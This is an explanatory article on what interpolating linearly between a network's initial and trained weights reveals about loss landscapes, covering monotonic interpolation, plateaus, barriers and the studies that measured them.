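# What interpolating between initial and trained weights shows about neural network loss landscapes

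## What are the initial weights, the training path and the straight line between them?

Linear interpolation between initial and trained weights is a technique for studying how neural networks learn. A researcher takes the random numbers a network started with and the numbers it had at the end of training, mixes them in varying proportions, and measures how well the network performs at each mixture. This takes little computation because it needs only two saved copies of the network and no further training. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) introduced the technique.

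### Weights as a point, loss as a height

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The function it computes depends on adjustable numbers called weights. (Some of these numbers are usually called biases, but here they all count as weights.) The number of weights, d, is often in the millions for image classifiers and in the billions for large language models.

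A list of numbers can be treated as coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and d numbers fix a point in a space of d dimensions. Length, angle and straightness work there much as they do on paper. The distance between two weight settings is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding weights. Each point specifies a complete network, though nearly all of these networks are useless.

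The loss is a single number for how badly a network does on its data. For classification the standard choice is cross-entropy, which on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten labels has a loss of about 2.30; one that puts 90% on the correct label has a loss of about 0.11. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write the loss over n training examples as the average

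L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ is the list of weights, f_θ(xᵢ) the network's output on input xᵢ, yᵢ the correct answer, and ℓ the loss on one example. Many studies also report the error, the share of examples that the network labels wrongly. The two can come apart: a network that grows more confident in labels it already had right lowers its loss and leaves its error where it was.

Once the data are fixed, L depends only on the weights. The loss landscape is this function over all weight settings. *Landscaper* (2026) likens it to a height map. With two weights the comparison is exact, because the weights are the map coordinates and the loss is the altitude. With millions of weights, the only way to view the surface directly is to take a cut through it, and *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) points out that the researcher has to choose the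 line or plane of the cut. This can mislead, since a ridge across one line may not stop an optimizer that may be able to go around it in a million other directions, and a smooth slope along one line doesn't show what the loss is on either side.

### Training

The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is a list of d slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight grows. Taken together they point in the direction of steepest rise. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, over and over:

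θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ).

The learning rate is η. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and η is 0.1, the weight's next value is 0.30.

Computing an exact gradient requires a pass through the whole dataset for every step, which is too slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step is partly noise and may raise the loss on the full data. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain that the noise can make the process diverge if the learning rate is too large, but that a very small rate makes progress slow. With a sufficiently small rate, SGD ends up in a neighbourhood of a local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at all nearby points. Adam, a widely used relative of SGD, adjusts the step sizes during training.

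The initial weights, θ₀, are normally small random numbers. Setting them all to zero is a poor choice because the optimizer can get stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though the loss still decreases in some directions. Grosse uses this as his example of bad initialization in *Taylor Approximations*. The trained weights, θ_T, are the values after the last training step, T.

The training path is the sequence of weight settings θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T that the optimizer visits, from the initial weights θ₀ to the trained weights θ_T. A long run has far too many of these to store, so engineers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every so often. Checkpoints are only samples of the path, and the settings between them can't be recovered without repeating the run exactly.

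### The straight line

The straight line ignores all of this history and uses only the two ends:

θ(α) = (1−α)θ₀ + αθ_T, with α running from 0 to 1.

The formula gives the initial weights at α = 0 and the trained weights at α = 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its two values, so a weight that began at 0.02 and finished at 0.10 is at 0.06. So α is the fraction of the distance from the initial to the trained weights. It doesn't track training time, because a network may cover half that distance in the first tenth of its run.

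The network at α = 0.5 uses the average of the initial and trained weights, but it can perform much better or much worse than the average of the two endpoints because weights in one layer multiply the results of the layer before. Researchers have to run the network on data to find out, and they do so at a limited number of values of α. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) uses 50 equal steps unless stated otherwise. This method could miss a bump in the loss that is narrower than the spacing between steps.

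A function is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, if the line segment joining any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A convex loss never increases along a straight line to its minimum. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so this guarantee doesn't apply, and how the loss changes along the line has to be measured.

Three shapes come up again and again. The loss values below are invented, for a classifier with ten labels:

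| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 2.30 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Barrier | 2.30 | 2.50 | 2.90 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Plateau | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.27 | 2.00 | 0.10 |

In the top row, the loss never increases along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained weights. Lucas and colleagues call this property monotonic linear interpolation (MLI).

The second row contains a barrier, which is a rise in loss somewhere along the line. The barrier's height is the largest increase in loss from any point to a later one, here 2.90 − 2.30 = 0.60. This is essentially the measure that Lucas and colleagues propose. The rise can start after α = 0. For example, a curve that runs 2.30, 1.50, 1.90, 0.80, 0.10 has a barrier of height 0.40 even though it never returns to its starting level.

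Comparisons of two trained networks often use another definition of a barrier. *REPAIR* (2022) measures how far the loss at each point exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two endpoint losses, and takes the largest excess as the barrier. If two trained networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.20 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.15, the excess there is 1.15 − 0.15 = 1.00. This definition works well when the endpoints are about equally good, but it gives odd results on a line from initial to trained weights. In the plateau row, the mixture at α = 0.75 is 0.65, so the measured loss of 2.00 would count as a barrier of 1.35 even though the curve never rises. For lines that start at θ₀, "barrier" therefore means an actual rise in the loss.

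A plateau is a stretch of the line on which the loss or error stays near its initial value. The loss in the third row stays within 0.03 of its start for half the distance, and nearly all of its drop comes in the last quarter. Error can be even flatter: in the setting that *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) analyses, it equals 1 − 1/k over a whole range of α, where k is the number of labels. With ten equally common labels that is 90%, no better than random guessing. A plateau is compatible with MLI because a curve can stay almost flat without ever rising.

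### Slope and curvature around a point

The straight line is one direction among countless others. To describe what happens when the weights move a short way in any direction, mathematicians use the second-order expansion of the loss. For a small change δ to the weights,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The first term on the right is the current loss. The second is the effect of the slope, found by multiplying each weight's change by the slope for that weight and adding the results. The third is the effect of curvature, which is how the slope changes as the weights move. H is the Hessian, a d × d table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j increases. If training has brought the gradient close to zero, the second term is negligible, and the effect of a small weight change on the loss depends on the Hessian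 alone.

Take a made-up network with two weights, trained to the point (0, 0), whose loss nearby is

L(w₁, w₂) = 0.10 + 50w₁² + 0.005w₂².

Its Hessian has 100 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving 0.1 along w₁ raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.60, while the same move along w₂ raises it by only 0.00005. w₂ would have to move 10 units to raise the loss by the same 0.50. The landscape is therefore a narrow trench, steep along w₁ and flat along w₂, and how far the weights can move before the network stops working depends on the direction.

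In a real network, the steep directions rarely line up with single weights. They usually change many weights at once, in fixed proportions. These directions are given by the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to each other, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the steepest direction. At a minimum, a small change of a given size raises the loss most when it is along this direction. A negative eigenvalue means the surface bends downwards along its eigenvector. Where the curvature is zero, the second-order expansion can't show whether the surface bends up or down, which depends on higher-order terms.

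For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so nobody writes it out. Grosse explains that software can instead compute the product of the Hessian with any chosen direction, which takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient and is enough to find the curvature along that direction. The more serious limitation is that the expansion is local. It may describe the loss very well near the trained weights and still be badly wrong near the initial weights, at the other end of the straight line.

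### Random changes in many dimensions

A random change, unlike a carefully aimed one, adds to each weight an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Such changes have two counterintuitive properties, both of which come from the large number of weights.

The squared length of a random change to d weights is a sum of d squares, each σ² on average, so the length is close to σ√d. With σ = 0.001, a change to a network of a million weights has length 1, and a change to a network of a billion weights has length about 32, although the typical change to each weight is the same. The length also varies little. Vershynin proves in *High-Dimensional Probability* that for σ = 1 it typically differs from √d by an amount that does not grow with d. For the million-weight network, this means a length of 1 give or take roughly 0.001. A comparison between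 small and large models can therefore come out differently depending on whether the researcher fixes σ or the total length.

The second fact is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If two directions have length 1, multiplying their coordinates pair by pair and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero for a right angle. For random directions, the products are positive about as often as negative and nearly cancel. Vershynin shows that the square of the sum averages exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so the sum is typically about 1/√d in size. For a million weights that is 0.001, which puts the angle within about 0.06 degrees of 90. Bandeira and colleagues picture one direction as the north pole; in high dimensions, almost the whole sphere lies close to the equator. Published guarantees can be much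 looser than the typical behavior. For 100,000 dimensions, *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) derives a bound of 6 degrees from perpendicular, with probability at least 0.9, while the typical deviation is about 0.2 degrees.

The same arithmetic holds when only one of the two directions is random and the other is fixed in advance, such as a steep direction. A random change of length 1 to a million weights moves the network only about 0.001 along the fixed direction, and almost all of the change is perpendicular to it. In the two-weight example, a typical random change would have a large component in the steep direction. The million-weight result depends on the random direction being chosen independently of the fixed one. Successive training steps all descend the same loss, so they are not independent, and the result doesn't imply that they are perpendicular to one another.

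### Two ways back

Two routes lead from the trained weights θ_T back to the initial weights θ₀. One is the straight line, along which α falls from 1 to 0. The other follows the training path backwards through its checkpoints. The two routes need not meet between their endpoints, and Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe state that SGD does not follow the straight line.

Suppose a network with two weights starts at (0, 0), learns the first weight and reaches (1, 0), then learns the second and finishes at (1, 1). The training path passes through (1, 0), where the network has learned the first weight but hasn't started on the second. The straight line between the initial and trained weights instead passes through (0.5, 0.5), where both weights are half learned, a state the network was never in during training. The loss can differ along the two routes because they pass through different weights.

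## What happens to the loss along the straight line, and does it show that training was easy?

On small networks, the loss usually falls smoothly from the initial to the trained weights. On larger image classifiers, it often stays near its starting value for most of the line and drops only at the end, and with some training settings it rises along the way. In 2014, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe took the smooth fall they saw as a sign that their networks were easy to train. Later work gives little support to that reading, mainly because researchers can greatly change the shape of the curve without making training fail.

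### Running the experiment

At each value of α, a researcher loads the mixed weights into the network, runs it on a fixed set of examples and records the average loss, usually along with the error. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe measured the loss over the whole training set, not over the small batches SGD uses. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, used test examples, which the network never trained on, because running through his largest training set at every point would have taken too much computation. The choice of examples probably has little effect on the shape of the curve, since Lucas and colleagues saw the same patterns on training data and held-out data.

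Batch normalization, which came into wide use after 2015, matters more. A batch-normalization layer takes each signal it receives, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch, and it keeps running averages of both for use after training. These averages describe the signals that one set of weights produces, so they don't match the signals produced by a mixture of two sets.

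Interpolating the stored variances can give the wrong variance for the weights between the endpoints. Suppose a signal is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the two inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The signal's variance is then w₁² + w₂². If training moves the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the variance is 1 at both ends, so interpolating the stored values gives 1 everywhere on the line. But the halfway weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the true variance there is 0.5. The layer therefore divides by 1 instead of about 0.71, which makes the signal almost 30% too weak. After ten such layers in a row, only about 3% of the signal would be left.

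Lucas and colleagues therefore discard the stored statistics at every α and compute new ones from a full pass over the training data before they measure the loss. They interpolate the learned scale and shift like any other weights. With 50 steps along the line, each curve requires 50 extra passes over the data. The recomputation seems worthwhile given a result in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021). In a trained network, Vlaar and Frankle moved only the stored means and variances of one block of layers from their initial to their final values. Those statistics alone appeared to determine the curve they got from moving the entire block.

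### The smooth curves of 2014

The seven models in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* all did well on the benchmarks of their day. Several classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using different kinds of units. The best of these averaged 78.2 mistakes on 10,000 test images. It was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and it was trained partly on images altered to fool it. The set also included a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), a recurrent network that modeled English text, a generative model called an MP-DBM, and simplified linear models that the researchers could analyze exactly.

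The loss was typically flat very close to the initial weights, then fell smoothly in a roughly convex curve and leveled off near the trained weights. Someone who knew the right direction from the start could have trained such a network reasonably well with a coarse line search, which means trying a few step lengths along that direction.

To check for small bumps between these measurements, the researchers measured the loss of one MNIST network at 200 points along the whole line, another 200 in its first hundredth and another 200 in its last hundredth. They disabled dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, because its randomness would have shown up in such closely spaced measurements. They found no small bumps.

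Two models behaved differently. The CIFAR-10 network had a fairly wide but not very tall barrier near its initial weights, which the researchers thought might come from initial weights that were too large. The MP-DBM had a second, high-loss local minimum on the line, and SGD went far around it during training. The MP-DBM's initial weights were also unusually large.

At the time, many researchers believed that local minima and other obstacles made neural networks very hard to train, and had invented elaborate procedures to get around them. A straight path without obstacles was evidence against this. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe concluded that SGD succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize." They thought SGD still had to find a good direction among a huge number of them, which was difficult but much easier than getting past complicated obstacles.

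They attached several cautions to this. All their models were successful, perhaps because other researchers had already searched for settings that make SGD work. The loss on a small batch might have a rougher landscape than the loss on the full data. SGD also doesn't follow the line. In an appendix, they plotted the loss between the line and the points that SGD actually visited. Most models showed nothing unusual there, but the maxout network with altered training images had a low but very steep obstacle, even though its loss curve along the line was smooth. The obstacle confined SGD to a narrow canyon and kept it away from the line.

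### Larger image classifiers

By 2020 the original study's networks were out of date. Frankle repeated the experiment on four image classifiers: a small fully connected network for MNIST, two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 (VGG-16 and ResNet-20), and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks practical to train. He measured the loss at 100 evenly spaced points along the line and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

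The MNIST network gave the same result as in 2014. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, however, the loss stayed close to its initial value along most of the line and fell only near the trained weights. For ResNet-50, there was no detectable fall before the endpoint, so the whole improvement took place within about the last hundredth of the distance. The loss also rose slightly at α of about 0.6 for ResNet-20 and 0.99 for ResNet-50.

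These curves come close to satisfying MLI, since the loss hardly rises anywhere. But they are useless for a coarse line search. Someone who tested the ResNet-50 at every tenth of the distance from the initial weights to the trained ones, up to nine tenths, would see no improvement and might well conclude that the direction was wrong. Frankle also suggests that a line from the initial weights may be a trivial test, because an untrained network performs so badly. When he started the lines from slightly later checkpoints on the larger networks, barriers appeared.

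Frankle doesn't mention recomputing batch-normalization statistics in describing his method, so mismatched statistics may have lengthened some of his plateaus. They can't be the whole explanation for plateaus, because *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* reports them in a VGG-16 without batch normalization.

### How often the loss rises

Lucas and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and counted how many violated MLI. Most settings made little difference, including the network's width and depth, the type of unit and the batch size. The exceptions were a large learning rate, batch normalization, and optimizers such as Adam that adapt their step sizes. The table gives the share of networks whose loss rose somewhere on the line, for classifiers of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each entry is based on 4 to 24 networks, and a dash means that no network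 trained successfully.

| Learning rate | SGD with batch normalization | SGD without | Adam with batch normalization | Adam without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.003 | 0% | 0% | 68% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 100% | – |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0% | 100% | – |
| 1.0 | 83% | 0% | 100% | – |
| 3.0 | 100% | 0% | – | – |

With batch normalization, the failure rate rises from zero or near zero to 100% as the learning rate grows, and it rises at much lower learning rates with Adam than with SGD. Without batch normalization, failures are rare with either optimizer. The two optimizers' learning rates aren't directly comparable, since Adam rescales its steps and normally runs with a smaller rate.

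The pattern is less consistent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes). For SGD with batch normalization, 38% of networks broke MLI at a learning rate of 0.003, 6% at 0.03 and 35% at 0.3. The optimizer had a clearer effect, with networks trained with Adam breaking MLI 3.2 times as often as those trained with SGD.

The choice of initial weights can matter more than batch normalization. Among ResNets for CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, 54% failed after training with SGD and 77% after training with Adam. When Lucas and colleagues kept batch normalization but started each block of layers so that it passed its input through unchanged, the failure rate fell to zero for SGD and to 27% for Adam.

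All the networks in these counts reached a low training loss, below 0.1 for those in the table, so a barrier on the line did not prevent successful training. The counts leave out runs that failed to train, so we cannot tell from them whether barriers are more common when training goes badly.

### Other kinds of network

There is less evidence from outside image classification. The newest replication from random initial weights concerns networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting labeled data. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* describes 60 training runs on a one-dimensional problem, with two loss functions, initial weights at one, two and five times the standard size, and ten repeats of each combination. The loss fell steadily along the line in all 60. These runs all used Adam, but the learning rate was 0.001 and the networks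 were tiny, which may explain why none failed despite the failure rates above. In the table, none of the 24 networks that trained with Adam at that rate without batch normalization failed either.

Lucas and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer language model that learns to fill in missing words, on Esperanto text. They trained it twice from different initial weights, for one epoch each time, which took about two hours on a free graphics processor. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from either set of initial weights to either set of trained weights. This agrees with the 2014 result for a recurrent text model, but two short runs of one small model are weak evidence about language models of the size that companies now train.

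Two studies examine large language models, but both start from the weights of an already trained model. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reports no sharp barriers between base models and their post-trained versions. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) covers reinforcement learning in which a model earns a reward when its answer passes an automatic check. During this training, individual weights moved in nearly straight lines over time, with an R² mostly above 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Neither result therefore shows what the loss does on a line from random initial weights. The RoBERTa experiment still seems to be the closest test of that.

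### What a smooth line implies about difficulty

A smooth loss along the straight line does not show that training was easy. Drawing the line requires the trained weights, which are available only after training, so the loss can be perfectly smooth along the line even if those weights were extremely hard to find.

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* proves this with an explicit function,

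f(x, z) = −T(x, x, x) + ‖x‖⁴ + z⁴.

Here x is a list of numbers, z is a single number, and T is a three-dimensional table of coefficients that turns x into a number. Minimizing f requires finding the direction of x in which T gives the largest number. This problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Yet f falls in a convex curve along the whole straight line to the minimum from a starting point with x = 0 and z a little above 1. Along this line, x grows in the right direction while z shrinks to zero. The same appendix also gives a function that is easy to minimize although its value rises along the line.

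Finding a good direction is the entire difficulty in this function, whereas in the 2014 argument it was the lesser one. But the function was specially built, so it shows only that the inference from the loss along the line to easy training isn't logically valid. That loss could still be a good practical guide to how hard real networks are to train.

Experiments on real networks suggest that a steadily falling loss along the straight line isn't a good sign that training was easy. Lucas and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST with random ones, in steps of 2.5 percentage points. With entirely random labels there is no pattern to learn, so a network can only memorize. The loss fell monotonically along the line at every level. They also trained networks on between 10 and 60,000 examples, and the loss fell smoothly along the line even when it had been unstable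 during training. In several runs, SGD had passed over large rises in the loss that did not appear along the straight line.

The same researchers also drew lines to one set of trained weights from 15 random initial settings that had played no part in the run. The loss fell steadily along these lines if it had fallen steadily from the true starting point, and the lines had a barrier if the original did. Since the curve looks the same from starting points the optimizer never used, it provides little information about the route the optimizer took.

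A plateau is also a poor sign that training was difficult. In *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, smaller initial weights or additional layers made the plateau longer, but training succeeded in every setting.

### Line shape and test accuracy

Vlaar and Frankle tested the inference more systematically. They changed one part of a standard setup at a time and recorded the shape of the loss along the line and the trained network's accuracy on test images. The standard network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with SGD, and most results are averages over ten runs. This network reached 92.2% accuracy, and the loss along its line had a plateau followed by a sudden drop near the end.

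One of the settings they changed was weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. Their standard value was 0.0005.

| Change to training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Much less training data | Steady fall | Worse |
| Little or no weight decay | Barrier in some runs, steady fall in others | Worse |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | Steady fall | Worse |
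| Weight decay above 0.0005 | Plateau | Worse |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.001 or 0.1 | Steady fall | Worse than at 0.01 |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.01 | Plateau or barrier | Best of the three |
| No batch normalization | Steady fall | Worse |
| Start from weights trained on random labels | Higher barrier | Worse |
| Start from the top of a barrier | Steady fall | Better |

The last two changes were tested without weight decay. In one, the researchers first trained the network on completely random labels until it had memorized them all, then trained it on the real labels from there. Starting from the memorized weights lowered the final accuracy and raised the barrier between those weights and the new endpoint.

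The other experiment began with ordinary runs whose line had a barrier. The researchers started a new run from the mixture of weights at the barrier's highest point. The loss there was higher than at random initial weights, but the new run learned faster, had no barrier on its own line and reached 91.1% test accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the original. Starting a little before the top gave 91.1% and a little after gave 90.9%, so starting exactly at the top made little difference. The new runs probably did well because each mixture already contains part of the trained weights, although the loss doesn't reflect this. These results show that a high loss on the line doesn't mean SGD would have had trouble there.

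A steady fall in loss goes with worse accuracy in most of these rows but better accuracy in the last one. Plateaus occur with the best amount of weight decay and with too much. Vlaar and Frankle conclude that the shape of the loss curve along the line is not a reliable indicator of test accuracy, and their results support that well for this type of network. Lucas and colleagues had found much the same when they compared networks with and without MLI. On MNIST, average test accuracy was 97.1% with MLI and 96.9% without it. On CIFAR-10, it was 77.0% with MLI and 75.8% without it.

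Test accuracy doesn't measure how easy a network is to train, however. A network with very little data is easy to train but performs poorly on new images, so the 2014 argument would predict both its low accuracy and the steady fall in its loss. The experiments on starting weights also fit the original intuition. The bad start from random labels made the task harder and the barrier higher, while starting from the top of the barrier made training faster and removed the barrier. Vlaar and Frankle acknowledge that these experiments, taken alone, seem to show a connection between the barrier and difficulty. They also point out that nobody has precisely defined "easy to optimize". Their results are therefore stronger evidence about accuracy than about difficulty. The random-label and unstable runs of Lucas and colleagues are better evidence about difficulty.

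### The dispute over distance

To explain the barriers by something other than difficulty, Lucas and colleagues proposed that a network is more likely to break MLI when its weights move far from their initial values. Large learning rates, Adam and batch normalization all tend to increase that distance. Across their experiments, networks that moved only a short way consistently kept MLI.

They also tested the idea by switching optimizers partway through training. When a fully connected MNIST network trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 for all 200 epochs, its weights moved a distance of about 8, and the loss fell steadily along the line. When they switched to Adam after 50 epochs, the weights moved about 304. In every run with a switch to Adam, the loss rose somewhere on the line.

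A further experiment separated the direction of Adam's steps from their length. No run had a barrier with Adam's directions and SGD's step lengths, but every run had one with SGD's directions and Adam's step lengths, where the average distance was about 382. At least in this network, MLI failed because of the long steps, not their direction.

Vlaar and Frankle reject the distance between initial and trained weights as a reliable indicator of how the loss behaves along the line. They trained their ResNet-18 at three fixed learning rates and divided the distance the weights moved by the length of the initial weight vector. The ratio was 0.22 at a learning rate of 0.001, 0.88 at 0.01 and 1.03 at 0.1. The loss fell steadily along the line at the lowest and highest rates but not at the middle one, even though the weights moved farthest at the highest rate.

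This is an exception, but it isn't enough to refute the general tendency. The two larger distances are close together, and the comparison covers only three settings. How far the middle network departed from a steady fall is also unclear, because it is a plateau in the study's summary table but a barrier in the text. The ResNet-18 also used batch normalization, and Vlaar and Frankle's tests suggest that its stored statistics can affect the shape of such curves. The experiments with step lengths are still good evidence that long movements can cause barriers, but the results for the three learning rates show that distance alone doesn't predict which networks have them.

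### Measurements on the training path

Measuring the route SGD took is a more direct way to find out whether it met obstacles. In *No Wrong Turns*, Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023) ran each training process twice, identically. The first run supplied the trained weights. At each step of the second, they compared the downhill direction (the negative of the current batch's gradient) with the direction from the current weights to the trained weights. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if the downhill direction points straight at the trained weights, 0 if it is perpendicular, and negative if it points away from them.

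For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine was positive at every step and mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was above 0.0018 for most of training, with very few negative values in the first epoch and near the end. For a transformer trained to model Wikipedia text, it was positive throughout and exceeded 0.05 after the second epoch.

The title of the study refers to the sign of these numbers, which shows that the optimizer rarely moves away from the trained weights, but their size matters too. A cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, so each step is almost perpendicular to the direction of the trained weights. With the best possible step length, a step multiplies the remaining distance by √(1 − cos²), which is 0.99995 here, so halving the distance would take about 14,000 such steps.

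The positive sign is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the endpoint is wherever the run stopped. Each step helps determine that endpoint, so the step naturally points slightly toward it. The researchers demonstrate this with a random walk, which has no loss to reduce. In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the cosine between a step and the direction to the walk's endpoint is always positive and is about 1/√n, where n is the number of steps left. With 10,000 steps left, it is 0.01, well within the range they measured on CIFAR-10.

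The cosine stayed roughly constant for most of the networks' training, whereas in a random walk it rises as the end approaches. It also changed little when the researchers varied the random seed or the length of the run, between 100 and 280 epochs. They applied the same method to two artificial functions, one with very noisy gradients and one with many bumps. Both produced irregular values, some of them negative, so the method doesn't give a stable cosine for every function.

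These measurements don't rely on the straight line, and they support part of what Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe believed. In these runs, SGD made steady progress, and no obstacle reversed that progress for long. But Guille-Escuret and colleagues had first tuned the training settings for good validation accuracy, so these networks, like those studied in 2014, were ones that somebody had already found a way to train well.

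## Why is the line often free of barriers, and why does it have a plateau?

Nobody has proved that the loss must fall steadily along the line for the networks people train in practice. The existing proofs cover networks whose weights barely move and networks whose outputs change almost linearly, and neither kind of proof explains the plateau. The plateau arises because a network multiplies its layers together, so halving every weight in a ten-layer network shrinks its output about a thousandfold. The starting point seems to matter much less than the trained weights, because the loss curve usually has the same shape when the line starts from unrelated random weights.

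### Small movements

Suppose training ends at a minimum close to the initial weights. The gradient at θ_T is then zero, and a point on the line differs from θ_T by (1−α)(θ₀ − θ_T). The second-order expansion around θ_T becomes

L(θ(α)) ≈ L(θ_T) + ½(1−α)² (θ₀ − θ_T)ᵀH(θ₀ − θ_T).

The factor containing the Hessian H doesn't depend on α, and it can't be negative when H is evaluated at a minimum of the loss. The loss therefore falls in proportion to (1−α)², and three quarters of the drop occurs in the first half of the line. Lucas and colleagues apply this argument to "lazy training", in which a network finds good weights very near its starting point. The argument fails once the weights move too far for the expansion to hold.

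For very wide networks, they turn the argument into a theorem. It covers fully connected networks with hidden layers of equal width m, trained on squared error by gradient descent with a small learning rate. The training inputs must all differ, and small weight changes must be able to adjust the outputs on different examples independently. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, must have a slope that changes smoothly. That rules out the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

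Under these conditions, the weights move at most a constant divided by √m, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. The outputs can still change enough to fit the data because many weights each contribute a little. Curvature effects scale with the square of the distance, so they become negligible and the outputs are almost linear in the weights. A convex loss applied to linear outputs falls steadily to its minimum. The theorem guarantees that a sufficiently wide network has no barrier, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but it doesn't give the required width.

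If training changes only the last layer, the outputs are exactly linear in the changing weights. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) points out that a convex loss such as cross-entropy then guarantees MLI, however far the weights move. Ordinary training changes every layer, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

The plateau is evidence that many networks are outside the lazy regime. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* notes that outputs that are nearly linear in the weights produce a convex loss curve, which can't stay flat and then drop. Small weight movement might explain the roughly convex curves of 2014, but not the later curves of VGG-16 or ResNet-50.

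Even a perfectly bowl-shaped loss can rise near the end of the line if SGD stops on the far side of the minimum. Lucas and colleagues simulated this with a quadratic loss and noisy gradients, and the loss fell all the way along the line in only about half of the runs. With a small learning rate, the final rise was often too small to see on a grid of 50 points. Some slight violations of MLI may therefore reflect noise in the last training steps rather than a barrier between the initial and trained weights.

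### Nearly straight outputs

A network's outputs are easier to reason about than its weights because the loss is usually convex in the outputs. Lucas and colleagues take one input and follow the network's output, z(α), as α goes from 0 to 1. For a classifier with ten labels, z(α) is a list of ten scores, which the network later converts into probabilities. The scores trace a curve through ten-dimensional space.

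Let v̂(α) be the direction of this curve at α, as a vector of length 1. The Gauss length is

∫₀¹ ‖dv̂/dα‖ dα,

which is the total angle through which the curve turns. A straight line has a Gauss length of zero, and a quarter circle has one of π/2, or 90 degrees. An S-shaped curve doesn't cancel out, because turns in both directions add to the total.

Lucas and colleagues prove that squared-error loss falls all the way along the line if the curve is smooth, has a Gauss length less than π/2, and ends exactly at the correct output.

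The reason is geometric. If a curve turns through less than 90 degrees in total, its directions at any two moments are less than 90 degrees apart. Take two points on it, and let a be the displacement from the first point to the second and b the displacement from the second to the target. Since a and b are built from directions less than 90 degrees apart, a·b is positive. The squared distance from the first point to the target is

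‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + 2a·b + ‖b‖²,

which is greater than ‖b‖², the squared distance from the second. Squared error is the squared distance to the target, so it has fallen. A curve that moves away from its target has to turn through at least 90 degrees to get back.

The converse is false, because a curve can spiral inward, getting closer to its center at every moment while turning through any number of full circles. The theorem allows a plateau but doesn't explain it, because it doesn't restrict how fast the outputs move. They may hardly move for most of the line and then cover nearly the whole distance at the end.

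Lucas and colleagues prove that the Gauss length is small for some two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix and then another. The curve for such a network never turns through more than 180 degrees. The total turn stays below 90 degrees if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the two layers start as mirror images of each other, and the learning rate is small. Under these conditions, MLI holds with probability 1, even though the loss isn't convex in the weights.

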